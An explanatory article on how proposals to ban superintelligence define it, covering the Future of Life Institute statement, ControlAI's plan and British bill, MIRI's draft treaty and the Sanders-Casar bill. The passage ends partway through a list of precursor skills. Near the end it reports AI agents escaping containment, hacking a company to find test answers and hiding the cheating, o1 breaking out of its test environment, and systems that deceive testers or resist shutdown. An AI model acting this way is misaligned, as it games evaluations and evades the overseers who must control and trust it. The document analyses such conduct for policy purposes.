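# How proposals to ban superintelligence define what they would forbid

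## What is superintelligence, and why does a ban need to define it?

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means artificial intelligence far beyond human cognitive ability. Many leading AI companies aim to build it within the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Its signatories want to forbid building superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Other proposals are more detailed. Since 2024, campaigners have written a policy plan and a draft treaty, and British and US legislators have put forward bills. The proposals use similar terms but would forbid different things. Some compare AI with what people can do, some describe the damage it could cause, and most also rely on something easier to measure, such as the amount of computing used to build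 a system.

The House of Lords Library, which briefs the upper house of the British Parliament, describes AI broadly as the ability of computers to do things that normally take human intelligence. An AI system is a program, or several programs working together, with some of that ability. Developers of modern systems start with a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run a process that alters them until the network does well on examples or practice tasks, instead of writing the rules by hand. This process is called training, and it produces a model. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write software, is called inference. The size of a training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). Much of the difficulty in defining superintelligence arises because a law against *developing* it has to apply during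 training, before anyone has a finished model to examine.

A narrow system does one kind of task. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins but can't draft a letter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across cognitive tasks generally, though people who use the term rarely agree on the details. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary from the Institute for Law & AI, lists about twenty definitions of AGI by task performance alone. One requires a system to solve "almost all tasks that humans can solve", while another requires only human performance across "a wide range" of them.

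Superhuman performance also comes in degrees. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work, calls a machine weakly superhuman at a task if it usually beats even the best human, and strongly superhuman if it beats everyone by a significant margin. Humans can already play some games perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could only match them there. The entry therefore uses "superintelligent" only for a system that is strongly superhuman, or at least perfect, in every cognitive field.

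### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He used this definition to argue that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, and that human survival depended on building it early. Many who now want a ban also expect runaway progress, but they see it as a reason not to build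 such a machine.

The modern term owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the subject to a wider audience. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". He deliberately requires superiority across many fields. As Wilks (2019) pointed out in a lecture on the dangers of AI, computers have long outperformed people in narrow fields from arithmetic to chess, and without this requirement a pocket calculator could qualify. Bostrom leaves open how such an intellect would work. He also distinguishes superintelligence through speed, through numbers and through quality of thought, in a chapter that the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarise.

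Both definitions work well enough in a book but would cause trouble as rules. Good's "all" means that a machine lacking a single skill, such as writing a decent joke, would fall outside the definition however powerful it was. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few gaps without fixing how many. Wilks quotes another wording of Bostrom's, in which a superintelligence has to do far better than "the best current human minds" in many broad fields of thought. This version compares the machine with the best minds rather than humans at large, and covers "many" fields rather than virtually all of them, differences that a prosecutor could not ignore.

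*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that people define AI to build it, to study its effects or to regulate it, and that a definition that suits one purpose may fail at another. This helps explain why Good's and Bostrom's definitions are a poor fit for a ban. They were asking what would happen if such a machine existed, while a legislator has to decide which machines people may make.

### What a definition does in a prohibition

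The definition in a ban states what the ban aims to prevent. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the British bill's sponsor campaign group ControlAI, opens with a purpose clause about preventing the development of artificial superintelligence systems in the United Kingdom, so the rest of the bill depends on what counts as such a system.

The definition also determines whom a court may punish and what officials may destroy. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the US bill, Sanders and Casar say that a person who violates or tries to get round the prohibition could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty". A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence.

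Everyone else reads the same clause to find out what remains lawful. A laboratory that wants to train a model for drug discovery needs to know beforehand whether the ban would cover it. If the laboratory's lawyers cannot tell, it may drop a harmless project, or go ahead with a dangerous one and argue afterwards about what the clause means.

A rule can forbid too much or too little. A standard example is a "no vehicles" sign at a park gate, which legal philosophers have argued over since H. L. A. Hart used it in the 1950s. Suppose the council put up the sign to keep walkers safe. Taken literally, the rule is over-inclusive because it forbids things the council had no wish to stop, such as an ambulance on its way to someone with a heart attack. It is also under-inclusive because it allows a galloping horse, which is not a vehicle but may do more harm than a slow car. The council can add an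 exception for ambulances (a carve-out) and forbid horses too, but it will then face questions about other cases, such as police cars and large dogs.

A ban on superintelligence needs a careful definition because the stakes are high. An over-inclusive definition could criminalize people who use AI to predict protein shapes, while an under-inclusive one could allow the system the ban was meant to prevent. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whose work the Institute for Law & AI's review draws on, puts avoiding both errors first among his requirements for a good legal definition. He adds that it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. These requirements conflict. A numerical threshold is easy to apply but goes out of date, while a phrase like "virtually all domains" will still make sense when the technology changes but is hard to apply to a particular machine.

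### Comparison, consequence and proxy

The proposals use three kinds of wording. A comparison definition compares a system with people. The Statement, for instance, concerns AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially every cognitive task. A consequence definition describes the harm a system could cause. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, a danger the American non-profit has long warned about. A proxy is something measurable that a rule uses in place of the capability itself. For example, a rule might restrict any model whose training takes more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). One text can combine these approaches. The US bill joins a comparison clause and a consequence clause with "or", and MIRI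 backs its consequence definition with limits on computing.

For a politician, the most natural way to define superintelligence is probably by comparison with humans. According to the Institute for Law & AI's review, Krafft and colleagues found that definitions based on human-like performance are more common among policymakers, while AI researchers more often define AI by its technical functions. Definitions based on human performance are easy to grasp and match what companies say they are trying to build, but it is hard to measure whether a system meets them. An AI system can pass a bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job, and experts dispute whether much can be learned about machines from tests designed for people.

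A consequence definition specifies the outcomes its drafters fear, regardless of what else the system can do. The review describes definitions based on dangerous capabilities as perhaps the most promising basis for regulation, but warns that nobody can be sure of listing every dangerous capability in advance and that experts still disagree about how to test for the known ones.

Proxies could avoid this problem, because an inspector can count chips or arithmetic steps before anything dangerous exists. Their record in other fields is mixed. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that threshold, which made it over-inclusive, and officials had to revise it six times within a decade. The controls became less effective at keeping computing power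 from US adversaries, and they may have held back American manufacturers.

The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s failed in a different way. Its drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and they banned placing such weapons "in orbit". Soviet engineers then developed a system that could carry nuclear warheads through space without technically putting them in orbit. The weapon was as dangerous as before, but the treaty's wording didn't cover it. A ban that defines superintelligence by how developers build it today could fail in the same way.

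### The proposals, October 2024 to September 2026

Six texts matter most here. None was law when it appeared, but some came much closer than others to becoming law.

- October 2024: ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan for preventing superintelligence. It has no legal standing.
- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute published the Statement, which calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It has drawn more than 71,000 signatures and binds nobody.
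- November 2025: MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft international agreement. It is a model text for governments. In the annotated version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the drafters write that they are "not well-versed in international law" and offer the treaty as an illustration.
- 18 March 2026: a cross-party group of British MPs tabled an amendment to a government bill on cyber security, a date given in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it contains a consequence definition and could, if passed, be the first definition of superintelligence in any law.
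- September 2026: Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, as ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* records. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) gave 8 September as the planned date. It is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual member and not the government brought it forward. Such bills very rarely become law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes.
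- 23 September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it faced long odds in a Congress under Republican control.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked the government to back the British bill, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

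The day before Sanders and Casar presented their bill, President Donald Trump used the word quite differently. He told the United Nations General Assembly that "all United States documents" would from then on call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, noted that the word already refers to intelligence beyond human capabilities, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant this. Trump went on to promise that the United States would encourage super intelligence and not rein it in.

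Loose usage of this kind can have legal effects. Courts in many countries give a term its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists mean by it. If Trump's usage caught on, an American statute that banned "superintelligence" without defining it might seem to cover every chatbot and spam filter in the country. The US bill defines artificial superintelligence, and a court would have to start from that definition.

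## Which humans, and how many tasks, do the Statement and the US bill compare AI with?

The Statement on Superintelligence explains the word "superintelligence" only in a paragraph of context before its central sentence, where the Future of Life Institute writes that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Statement has no definitions clause. Its central sentence begins "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and then gives the two conditions for lifting the prohibition.

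Strictly, this describes what companies are aiming for, and a company might fall short of its aim and still build something the signatories would want to stop. But nothing else in the Statement could serve as a definition, so most readers will use it as one. People who see only the central sentence don't have this description. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a March 2026 bill to halt the building of AI data centres, quotes that sentence as a sign of how worried experts are, but omits the description from the paragraph above it.

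The signatories seem to have had different things in mind. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, collects comments from some of them. The actor Stephen Fry wrote that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. The Statement describes superintelligence only by its performance. It mentions control in the first condition for lifting the prohibition, a scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. If superintelligence were uncontrollable by definition, nobody could meet that condition, and the prohibition would be permanent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell read the Statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Jon Wolfsthal, a former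 National Security Council official, wrote about AGI and didn't mention superintelligence.

The Statement is a petition, so it doesn't need statutory language. The Future of Life Institute wanted to make it common knowledge that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected at the time that the Statement lacked detail on how a moratorium would work. According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, the writer Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to develop the details. Anyone who does so has to decide what each word in the Statement's description of superintelligence means.

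### The Statement's description, word by word

"Significantly" sets a margin, but the Statement doesn't specify its size. A program that translates slightly better than the best human translator would not count as superintelligent at translation. The everyday sense of "significantly", "by a lot", fits the Statement better than the statistical sense, in which a tiny difference is significant if it is too consistent to be chance. The everyday sense is also close to what Arbital calls strongly superhuman.

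"All humans" sets the standard of comparison, and it is the hardest part of the phrase to pin down.

"Essentially all" sets the share of tasks and allows a few exceptions. Some are unavoidable, because AI cannot outperform people at tasks they already do perfectly, such as noughts and crosses. The exceptions could also include a few tasks that a very capable system happened to be bad at. Like Bostrom's "virtually all", the phrase does not specify a number.

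"Cognitive" excludes physical skill, so a system wouldn't need a body to qualify. In work that combines the two, such as surgery, a system that could tell a surgeon what to do at every moment of an operation would presumably have the cognitive skill, even if it couldn't hold a scalpel.

These terms fit together as an inequality. Suppose someone has drawn up a list of cognitive tasks and a way of scoring each one. Let a(t) be the AI system's score on task t, h(t) the human score that serves as the standard, and m the margin that counts as significant. The system significantly outperforms the standard on that task if

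a(t) ≥ h(t) + m

and it is superintelligent if this holds for at least a share s of the tasks on the list, where s is close to 1.

The result depends heavily on whose score is used as h(t). It could be the average person's score, the score of the best individual at that task, or the score that humanity could achieve by working together. Each of these is at least as high as the one before, because the best individual does at least as well as the average and a group can always give a task to its best member. A system that passes against humanity working together therefore also passes against the other two standards, but the reverse isn't always true. The invented scores below, out of 100, show how much the results can differ.

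| Task | Average adult | Best individual | Humanity jointly | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a contract | 10 | 80 | 82 | 85 |
| Prove a new theorem | 0 | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Design an airliner | 0 | 5 | 85 | 50 |

With a margin of 10 points, this system significantly outperforms the average adult on all three tasks, the best individual on one and humanity jointly on none. That one task is designing an airliner, where it beats the best individual because no single person can design one. It is still much worse at this than an aircraft manufacturer. Without a margin, it would beat the best individual on all three tasks.

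The word "all" rules out the average adult as the standard. In ordinary English it also suggests individuals rather than groups. A runner who beats all her rivals, for example, has beaten each of them, but she need not be faster than their relay team. The best individual is therefore the more natural standard. However, some of the harms in the Statement's context paragraph, such as human disempowerment and extinction, would require a system to prevail over governments and armies, and a system that could beat every individual might not be able to do that. Supporters of a ban could reasonably answer that they want to stop development well before a system can defeat humanity jointly, which makes the lower standard safer.

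Even with individuals as the standard, the phrase has two readings. The stricter reading requires the system to beat everyone on each of a long list of tasks. The looser one requires it to beat each person on nearly all tasks, and the exceptions may differ from person to person. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and 1,000 specialists, each better than the system at a different task and worse at the other 999. The system outperforms each specialist on 99.9% of tasks, but there is no task on which it outperforms all of them, so it is superintelligent only on the looser reading.

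The example is artificial, but a general model could easily know more law than any doctor and more medicine than any lawyer while the best doctors and lawyers remained better in their own fields. Bostrom and Good were thinking of a machine that also outperforms specialists in their own fields, and the Statement's signatories probably were too. A drafter who means that kind of machine would do better to write "the best human at each task" than "all humans".

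### Tools, and the looser wording in the press release

The Statement's context paragraph begins by saying that "innovative AI tools" may bring health and prosperity, then contrasts them with the superintelligence that companies are pursuing "alongside" them. The Future of Life Institute doesn't define "tool" there. In the press release, Hardin writes about controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, contrasts tools with smarter-than-human AI "designed to replace people".

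So a tool is controllable, has a specific purpose and leaves people in their jobs. These criteria have little to do with performance, so a program can be far better than any human at one task, as AlphaFold is at predicting protein shapes, and still be a tool. The comparison with humans wouldn't class such a program as superintelligence either, because it outperforms them at one task, not essentially all tasks.

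The leading companies' main products are general-purpose models, which fall between tools and superintelligence. A model that drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions doesn't solve one specific problem, and it may well replace people, so it is hardly a tool as the press release uses the word. But it isn't superintelligence either unless it beats everyone at nearly everything. Read literally, the Statement would not restrict such models, although some signatories' remarks suggest that they would like to stop much of this work too. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, for example, complained in the press release about AI that imitates humans and serves advertisements, and said that this was what companies meant by superintelligence.

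The press release also contains a second, looser definition of superintelligence: "artificial intelligence capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". It requires no margin and replaces "essentially all" with "most", so in the inequality m drops to zero and s falls from nearly 1 to just over a half. A system that narrowly beat the best humans at 60% of tasks would meet this definition but fall far short of the Statement's.

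This matters for the poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement. According to Hardin, 64% of Americans wanted nobody to build superintelligence before scientists agree that people can keep it safe and under control, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The press release doesn't include the questions or the definition that respondents read. Respondents may have been thinking of a system that outperforms humans at most tasks, one that does so at nearly all tasks, or whatever "superintelligence" suggested to them. The 64% is good evidence that the public is uneasy about very powerful AI, but weak evidence that it supports a prohibition with any particular boundary.

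The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who favour the status quo, which could include people with no opinion and people who would accept a race under regulation.

### How the US bill lowers the standard

Sanders has also used a standard close to the Statement's. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, from May 2026, he described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to operate independently beyond human control. The summary of the US bill that he and Casar released on 3 September is much broader. It has three parts:

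- AI systems whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks";
- AI systems that "can easily be modified" to have such capabilities;
- AI systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The comparison in the first part is easier to meet than the Statement's in every respect. A system qualifies even if it only equals humans. "A broad range" could be far less than half of all tasks. Sanders and Casar write of "human" performance without "all" or "best", so a prosecutor could argue that the standard is an ordinary adult.

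Together, "match" and "a broad range" describe AGI. According to a summary by BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, S. 2604, a Senate bill of July 2025 about AGI and national defence, defines AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Since "most" is more demanding than "a broad range", the superintelligence in the September summary may be easier to build than the AGI in S. 2604. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says that "superintelligence" generally refers to AI that surpasses AGI, which is a higher bar than the September summary sets.

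A ban that began only at superhuman ability might come too late if, as Good expected, a machine as capable as its designers could quickly design a better one. That is a reason to set the limit at AGI, but legislators would then be voting to ban AGI through a bill whose title suggests something different.

An earlier Senate bill also uses the phrase "match or exceed" but sets a higher bar. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which Legisletter's *S. 2938* outlines, would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models. To count as superintelligence under the bill, a system must match or exceed people across most domains, be able to work autonomously for long periods, and be able to modify itself. Because it must meet all three requirements, a model that is merely as good as people at many tasks would not qualify.

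Without the phrase about easy modification, a company could train a model to refuse certain work, or sell it without the software that lets it act on its own, and then point out that the product as sold falls short of the definition, even though a customer might undo this in an afternoon. In the inequality, the phrase replaces the system's own score a(t) with the best score it would reach after any easy change. But what counts as easy depends greatly on who makes the change. Further training that would be routine for a large laboratory is beyond most customers.

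The disempowerment part is a consequence definition, and because "or" joins it to the rest, a system could meet it without being generally capable. Its mention of the US government makes it broader. Overthrowing a government is hard, but a well-run disinformation campaign could be said to undermine one.

### Which wording is in the bill?

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September and unveiled its text on 23 September, and the descriptions from the two dates differ. Even on 3 September, the summary used the phrase "match or exceed", while the press release (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) described systems that "surpass human intelligence".

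Journalists who covered the US bill all describe a system that outperforms humans. The Associated Press report, which also ran as Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Roll Call describes one that exceeds human cognition "across domains". Stan (2026) gives the fullest description in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, writing that the system must beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

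| Wording | Humans compared | Required result | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, from the Future of Life Institute | all humans | significantly outperform | essentially all |
| Press release on the Statement, by Hardin | all humans | outperform | most |
| Summary of 3 September, by Sanders and Casar | unspecified | match or exceed | a broad range |
| Bill of 23 September, as Stan paraphrases it | unspecified | beat | most |

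These reports agree, which suggests that the drafters raised the standard between the two dates by removing "match" and changing "a broad range" to "most". But all three are paraphrases, and a reporter could easily have shortened "match or exceed" to "exceeds". None of the three mentions systems that could easily be modified, so the drafters may have removed that part too, or the reporters may have left it out. The disempowerment part remains, and according to Stan and the Associated Press it now also covers the destruction of humanity. Nobody reports that the bill now specifies which human AI is compared with.

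### What follows if a system meets the definition

The US bill would ban superintelligence permanently but eventually allow advanced AI, so a system's category would determine whether a company could ever legally build it. According to Stan, advanced AI means any system trained with 10^25 operations or more. Work on such systems would stop at once, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company could build or sell advanced AI if it had a charter from the department.

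Sanders and Casar would apply the prison terms and the "corporate death penalty", which usually means a company's forced dissolution, to anyone who violates "the pauses and prohibitions" or attempts to violate or circumvent them. A laboratory could therefore break the law without succeeding in building anything. They compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

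This structure supports a narrow reading of the definition. If "superintelligence" covered every model that matched ordinary people at many tasks, it would probably include most of the models that reach 10^25 operations. The department would then have few advanced systems left to charter, and the pause would have little effect. American courts try to avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute without a purpose. They might also consider that Casar, according to Roll Call, said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Still, a clear definition would protect a defendant, who could face 20 years in prison, better than an argument from the bill's structure.

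### Do today's general models already qualify?

The best AI models of late 2026 probably meet the definition as worded on 3 September. They write software, prove theorems, translate, and answer legal and medical questions, and they do most of these tasks better than an ordinary adult. That is a broad range of tasks on any normal use of the phrase.

Hardin records that when the Statement came out in October 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of its first signatories, said the most advanced systems might overtake most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years. The wording of 3 September sets a lower bar, since a system only has to match people rather than overtake them, and across a broad range of tasks rather than most.

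A defendant could still argue about what a "domain" is, because an AI might do well on separate exercises in architecture but be unable to deliver an architect's whole project. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to measure how well AI can deliver whole projects, using real ones from fields such as architecture and video game development. In October 2025 the best AI agent could automate 2.5% of them. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the figure doesn't indicate what current systems can do, but it does show how much a verdict can depend on the choice of tasks. The bill's summary uses the phrase "domains or tasks", which would seem to let a prosecutor pick whichever is easier to prove.

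The answer is less certain under the wording that Stan reports, which requires a model to beat humans in most domains or tasks. Today's best models could plausibly beat an ordinary adult in most of them, but it is much harder to show that they beat a good professional in each field. They don't appear to meet the Statement's description, which requires outperforming even the best people by a large margin at nearly everything.

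However, the US bill might cover current models through another provision. Casar pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Existing systems already have at least one of these capacities. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating.

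It isn't clear that the bill would ban such systems outright. Stan describes the ability to change one's own functions as a warning sign for the department to watch for. The announcements of 3 September also conflict over systems that can subvert shutdown commands. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders included them in the ban, but under the summary the new agency would supervise the removal of that ability. A company whose model deceives its testers would therefore have committed a crime under the first version, but would have a fault to fix under the second.

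## How do A Narrow Path and ControlAI's British bill define superintelligence?

ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, uses a comparison definition, which measures AI against people, as the Statement and the US bill do. The bill it drafted for Britain in 2026 uses a consequence definition, which doesn't mention human ability and defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to national security. In both texts, however, the rules about precursors determine more of what would be forbidden than the definition does. Precursors are the abilities, research aims and resources that ControlAI thinks lead towards superintelligence.

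### Smarter than whom?

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, explained the plan in an October 2024 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He described superintelligence as AI that is "smarter than humans across a general range of tasks" and said that in many cases it could be smarter than all humans combined. Later in the episode he called it AI smarter than any human, or than most humans combined. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI's strategy for getting its policies into law, uses the most demanding definition, "more intelligent than all of humanity combined".

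As with the Statement's "all humans", what a rule forbids depends largely on which version it adopts. ControlAI chose a low threshold. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, sets out rules of the same kind as the plan's, including that AI "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". This rule specifies no margin and omits the word "all". A company that had read only the campaign's description might think it could lawfully build a system that beat every individual but not humanity jointly, but the rule would have stopped the company much earlier.

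ControlAI fears superintelligence but would deliberately halt development earlier, at roughly human level. In the same submission, it argues that AGI would already be a severe danger, because the leading companies intend to hand much of their AI research over to such systems, and nobody would then control what followed. Miotti said the "danger territory" starts when a machine is generally as capable as a human.

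None of these definitions would help an inspector recognise superintelligence, as Miotti acknowledged, because intelligence has no unit of measurement. He compared this to studying temperature before thermometers, when people put one hand in hot water and the other in cold and noted the difference. If scientists knew how much intelligence made a system uncontrollable, governments could set a limit some way below that level. They don't know, so the plan relies mainly on rules that don't require measuring intelligence.

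### What Phase 0 would forbid or license

*A Narrow Path* describes Phase 0, the first of the plan's three phases, as a set of laws and institutions that countries should adopt immediately and that should keep anyone from building superintelligence for the next 20 years. Miotti said that the number was partly a way to make the authors ask whether the measures together would hold for 20 years, and not just whether each would help a little.

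*Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024), a blog post written soon after the plan came out, lists its four safety conditions:

- no AIs improving AIs;
- no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment;
- no unbounded AIs;
- a limit on general intelligence, so that AI cannot reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

Only the last of these repeats the definition. Miotti argued that the first two are needed to protect everything else, because any limit is useless if an AI can improve itself past it or leave the place where the limit applies.

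The rule on AIs improving AIs applies to what ControlAI calls found systems. These are programs that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation, as with large language models, rather than by writing out the instructions. According to the *Critique of The Narrow Path*, the plan would forbid AIs from playing "a major role" in improving other AIs, but a programmer could still let an assistant correct typos or write trivial functions. Miotti said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that GPT-4 helping considerably with the development of GPT-5 would break the rule, but using AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development or to design chips would not.

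The critic expected the word "major" to make the rule either too restrictive to implement or too weak to matter. Many programmers let an AI assistant draft a function they could have written themselves, and then edit it. This saves time, but it isn't clear how much time the assistant must save for its role to count as major. In the discussion under the announcement of *A Narrow Path*, its authors replied that the rule applied only to found systems, which left most harmless software alone. A commenter answered that the rule was still onerous because ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI systems are found systems.

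The commenter was right about the leading laboratories. The restriction spares people who write ordinary software, but Miotti noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were using their current models to help their engineers build the next ones faster. The laboratories rely on their models much more now. The rule would forbid a large part of how they work, as ControlAI intends, so it is not a minor restriction for them.

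In the version of the escape rule that ControlAI sent to the US government, an AI must not leave its designated environment. It also must not access outside systems, even with permission, if the regulator considers this unsafe. An owner who gave an AI agent unrestricted internet access could therefore break the rule even if the agent never escaped.

Miotti cited OpenAI's model o1 as an example of an escape. During a test in 2024, OpenAI gave the model a broken hacking challenge that could not be solved as intended. The model gained access to the machine running the test, started a new environment there and used it to solve the challenge. It got through one barrier but did not leave the server. People disagree about whether this was a breakout, and Miotti wanted outside inspectors, not the company, to settle such questions.

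An unbounded AI is one whose developer cannot show in advance what it will be unable to do. An image model trained only on scans to detect cancer is bounded, because its developer can say with confidence that it won't hack anything. A general-purpose model usually isn't, since people keep discovering new abilities months after its release. The plan doesn't rule out such models altogether, because a developer could make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, covering only the capabilities that worry the regulator. For example, Miotti suggested that a developer might show that a general model was trained on no chemistry and could not have worked it out from other material. This would be hard to prove for a model trained on much of the internet.

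The limit on general intelligence works mainly through licences. ControlAI proposed three of them in its submission:

- a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the same figure that marks advanced AI in the US bill;
- a compute licence for data centres and cloud providers that operate above 10^17 FLOP per second;
- an application licence for anyone who builds a product on a licensed model, who would have to declare its purpose and sector.

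The first two thresholds fit together. A data centre running at 10^17 operations per second would need

10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds,

or a little over three years, to train a model that required a licence. An operator small enough to escape licensing could not quickly and secretly train a model that was large enough to need it. Miotti used similar reasoning to defend a cap on the computing power of each data centre. He compared it to the "breakout time" in nuclear arms control, the period a cheating state would need to build a weapon. Someone who wanted to break the limits would have to smuggle in more chips and would still need years.

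Computing power is only a proxy for an AI's ability, and Miotti listed ways it fails. Better algorithms get more ability from the same amount of training, and models such as o1 improve by using more computation when they answer a question. The plan therefore has a second trigger for a licence. Officials would test an AI on the same tasks as remote workers, and if it outperformed them, the law would treat it as though it had crossed the compute threshold. This test also compares AI with humans, but it is much more practical than "smarter than humanity" because employers already measure what remote workers produce.

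Under these rules a regulator would seldom have to decide whether a system was superintelligent, because the rules, if they worked, would stop development before that question arose. The regulator would instead count computing operations, compare work, examine safety cases and look for signs of escape or self-improvement.

### The British bill's definition

ControlAI had published a full draft of the British bill by May 2026. Alex Sobel introduced a version in September. Its definition, as the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes it, is the same as the draft's except that it has "capability" instead of "capabilities". Pinsent Masons also describes new criminal offences, controls on precursors and a duty to seek a global ban, all of which appear in the draft. Finer details, such as the wording of the offences, may have changed.

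Under section 3 of the draft, an artificial superintelligence system is an AI system that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police) as they carry out their functions. The draft defines an AI system broadly, as any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance.

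A prosecutor would have to prove that the system could do serious damage, and that it could do so by overcoming one of the four authorities. The second part looks easy to prove, because any one of the five verbs is enough and circumventing the police may take very little. An app that learns where officers set up speed traps and warns drivers circumvents the police, and it falls outside the definition only because it doesn't seriously damage national security.

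The link between the two parts could also exclude dangerous AIs. Sobel told Parliament that a superintelligent AI could seize control of critical infrastructure. Power companies, hospitals and banks are not among the four authorities, so an AI able to black out the country would qualify only if a court accepted that it did its damage by defeating one of the four, such as the police or the government. A court would probably accept this for a long national blackout, but the argument would be harder to make for an attack on the banks.

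Section 3 of the bill doesn't require the system to act on its own or to be able to upset international stability. Sobel and ControlAI's amendment on data centre shutdowns, proposed earlier in the year, counted a system as superintelligence only if it could "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upset international stability. Under the bill's wording, a system that could cripple the police only when a skilled criminal directed it might count as superintelligence, although Sobel described "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command".

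Nobody can directly test whether an AI could defeat the British army, so a jury would have to rely on expert predictions, and the experts would disagree. The draft therefore adds a second layer of definitions based on abilities that developers can test.

### Four precursor skills, exercised "independently"

Under section 5, a precursor skill is an ability for which greater proficiency is reasonably regarded as a sign that a system is getting close to superintelligence. The home secretary would have to list four of them in regulations:

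- Cyberattack: gaining unauthorised access to computer systems or networks.
- Manipulation: getting people to do things that would foreseeably cause serious harm to themselves or others, or that would endanger public safety, public health or national security.
- Acquiring money: obtaining or directing enough assets, credit or income to pay for infrastructure, services, staff or other resources.
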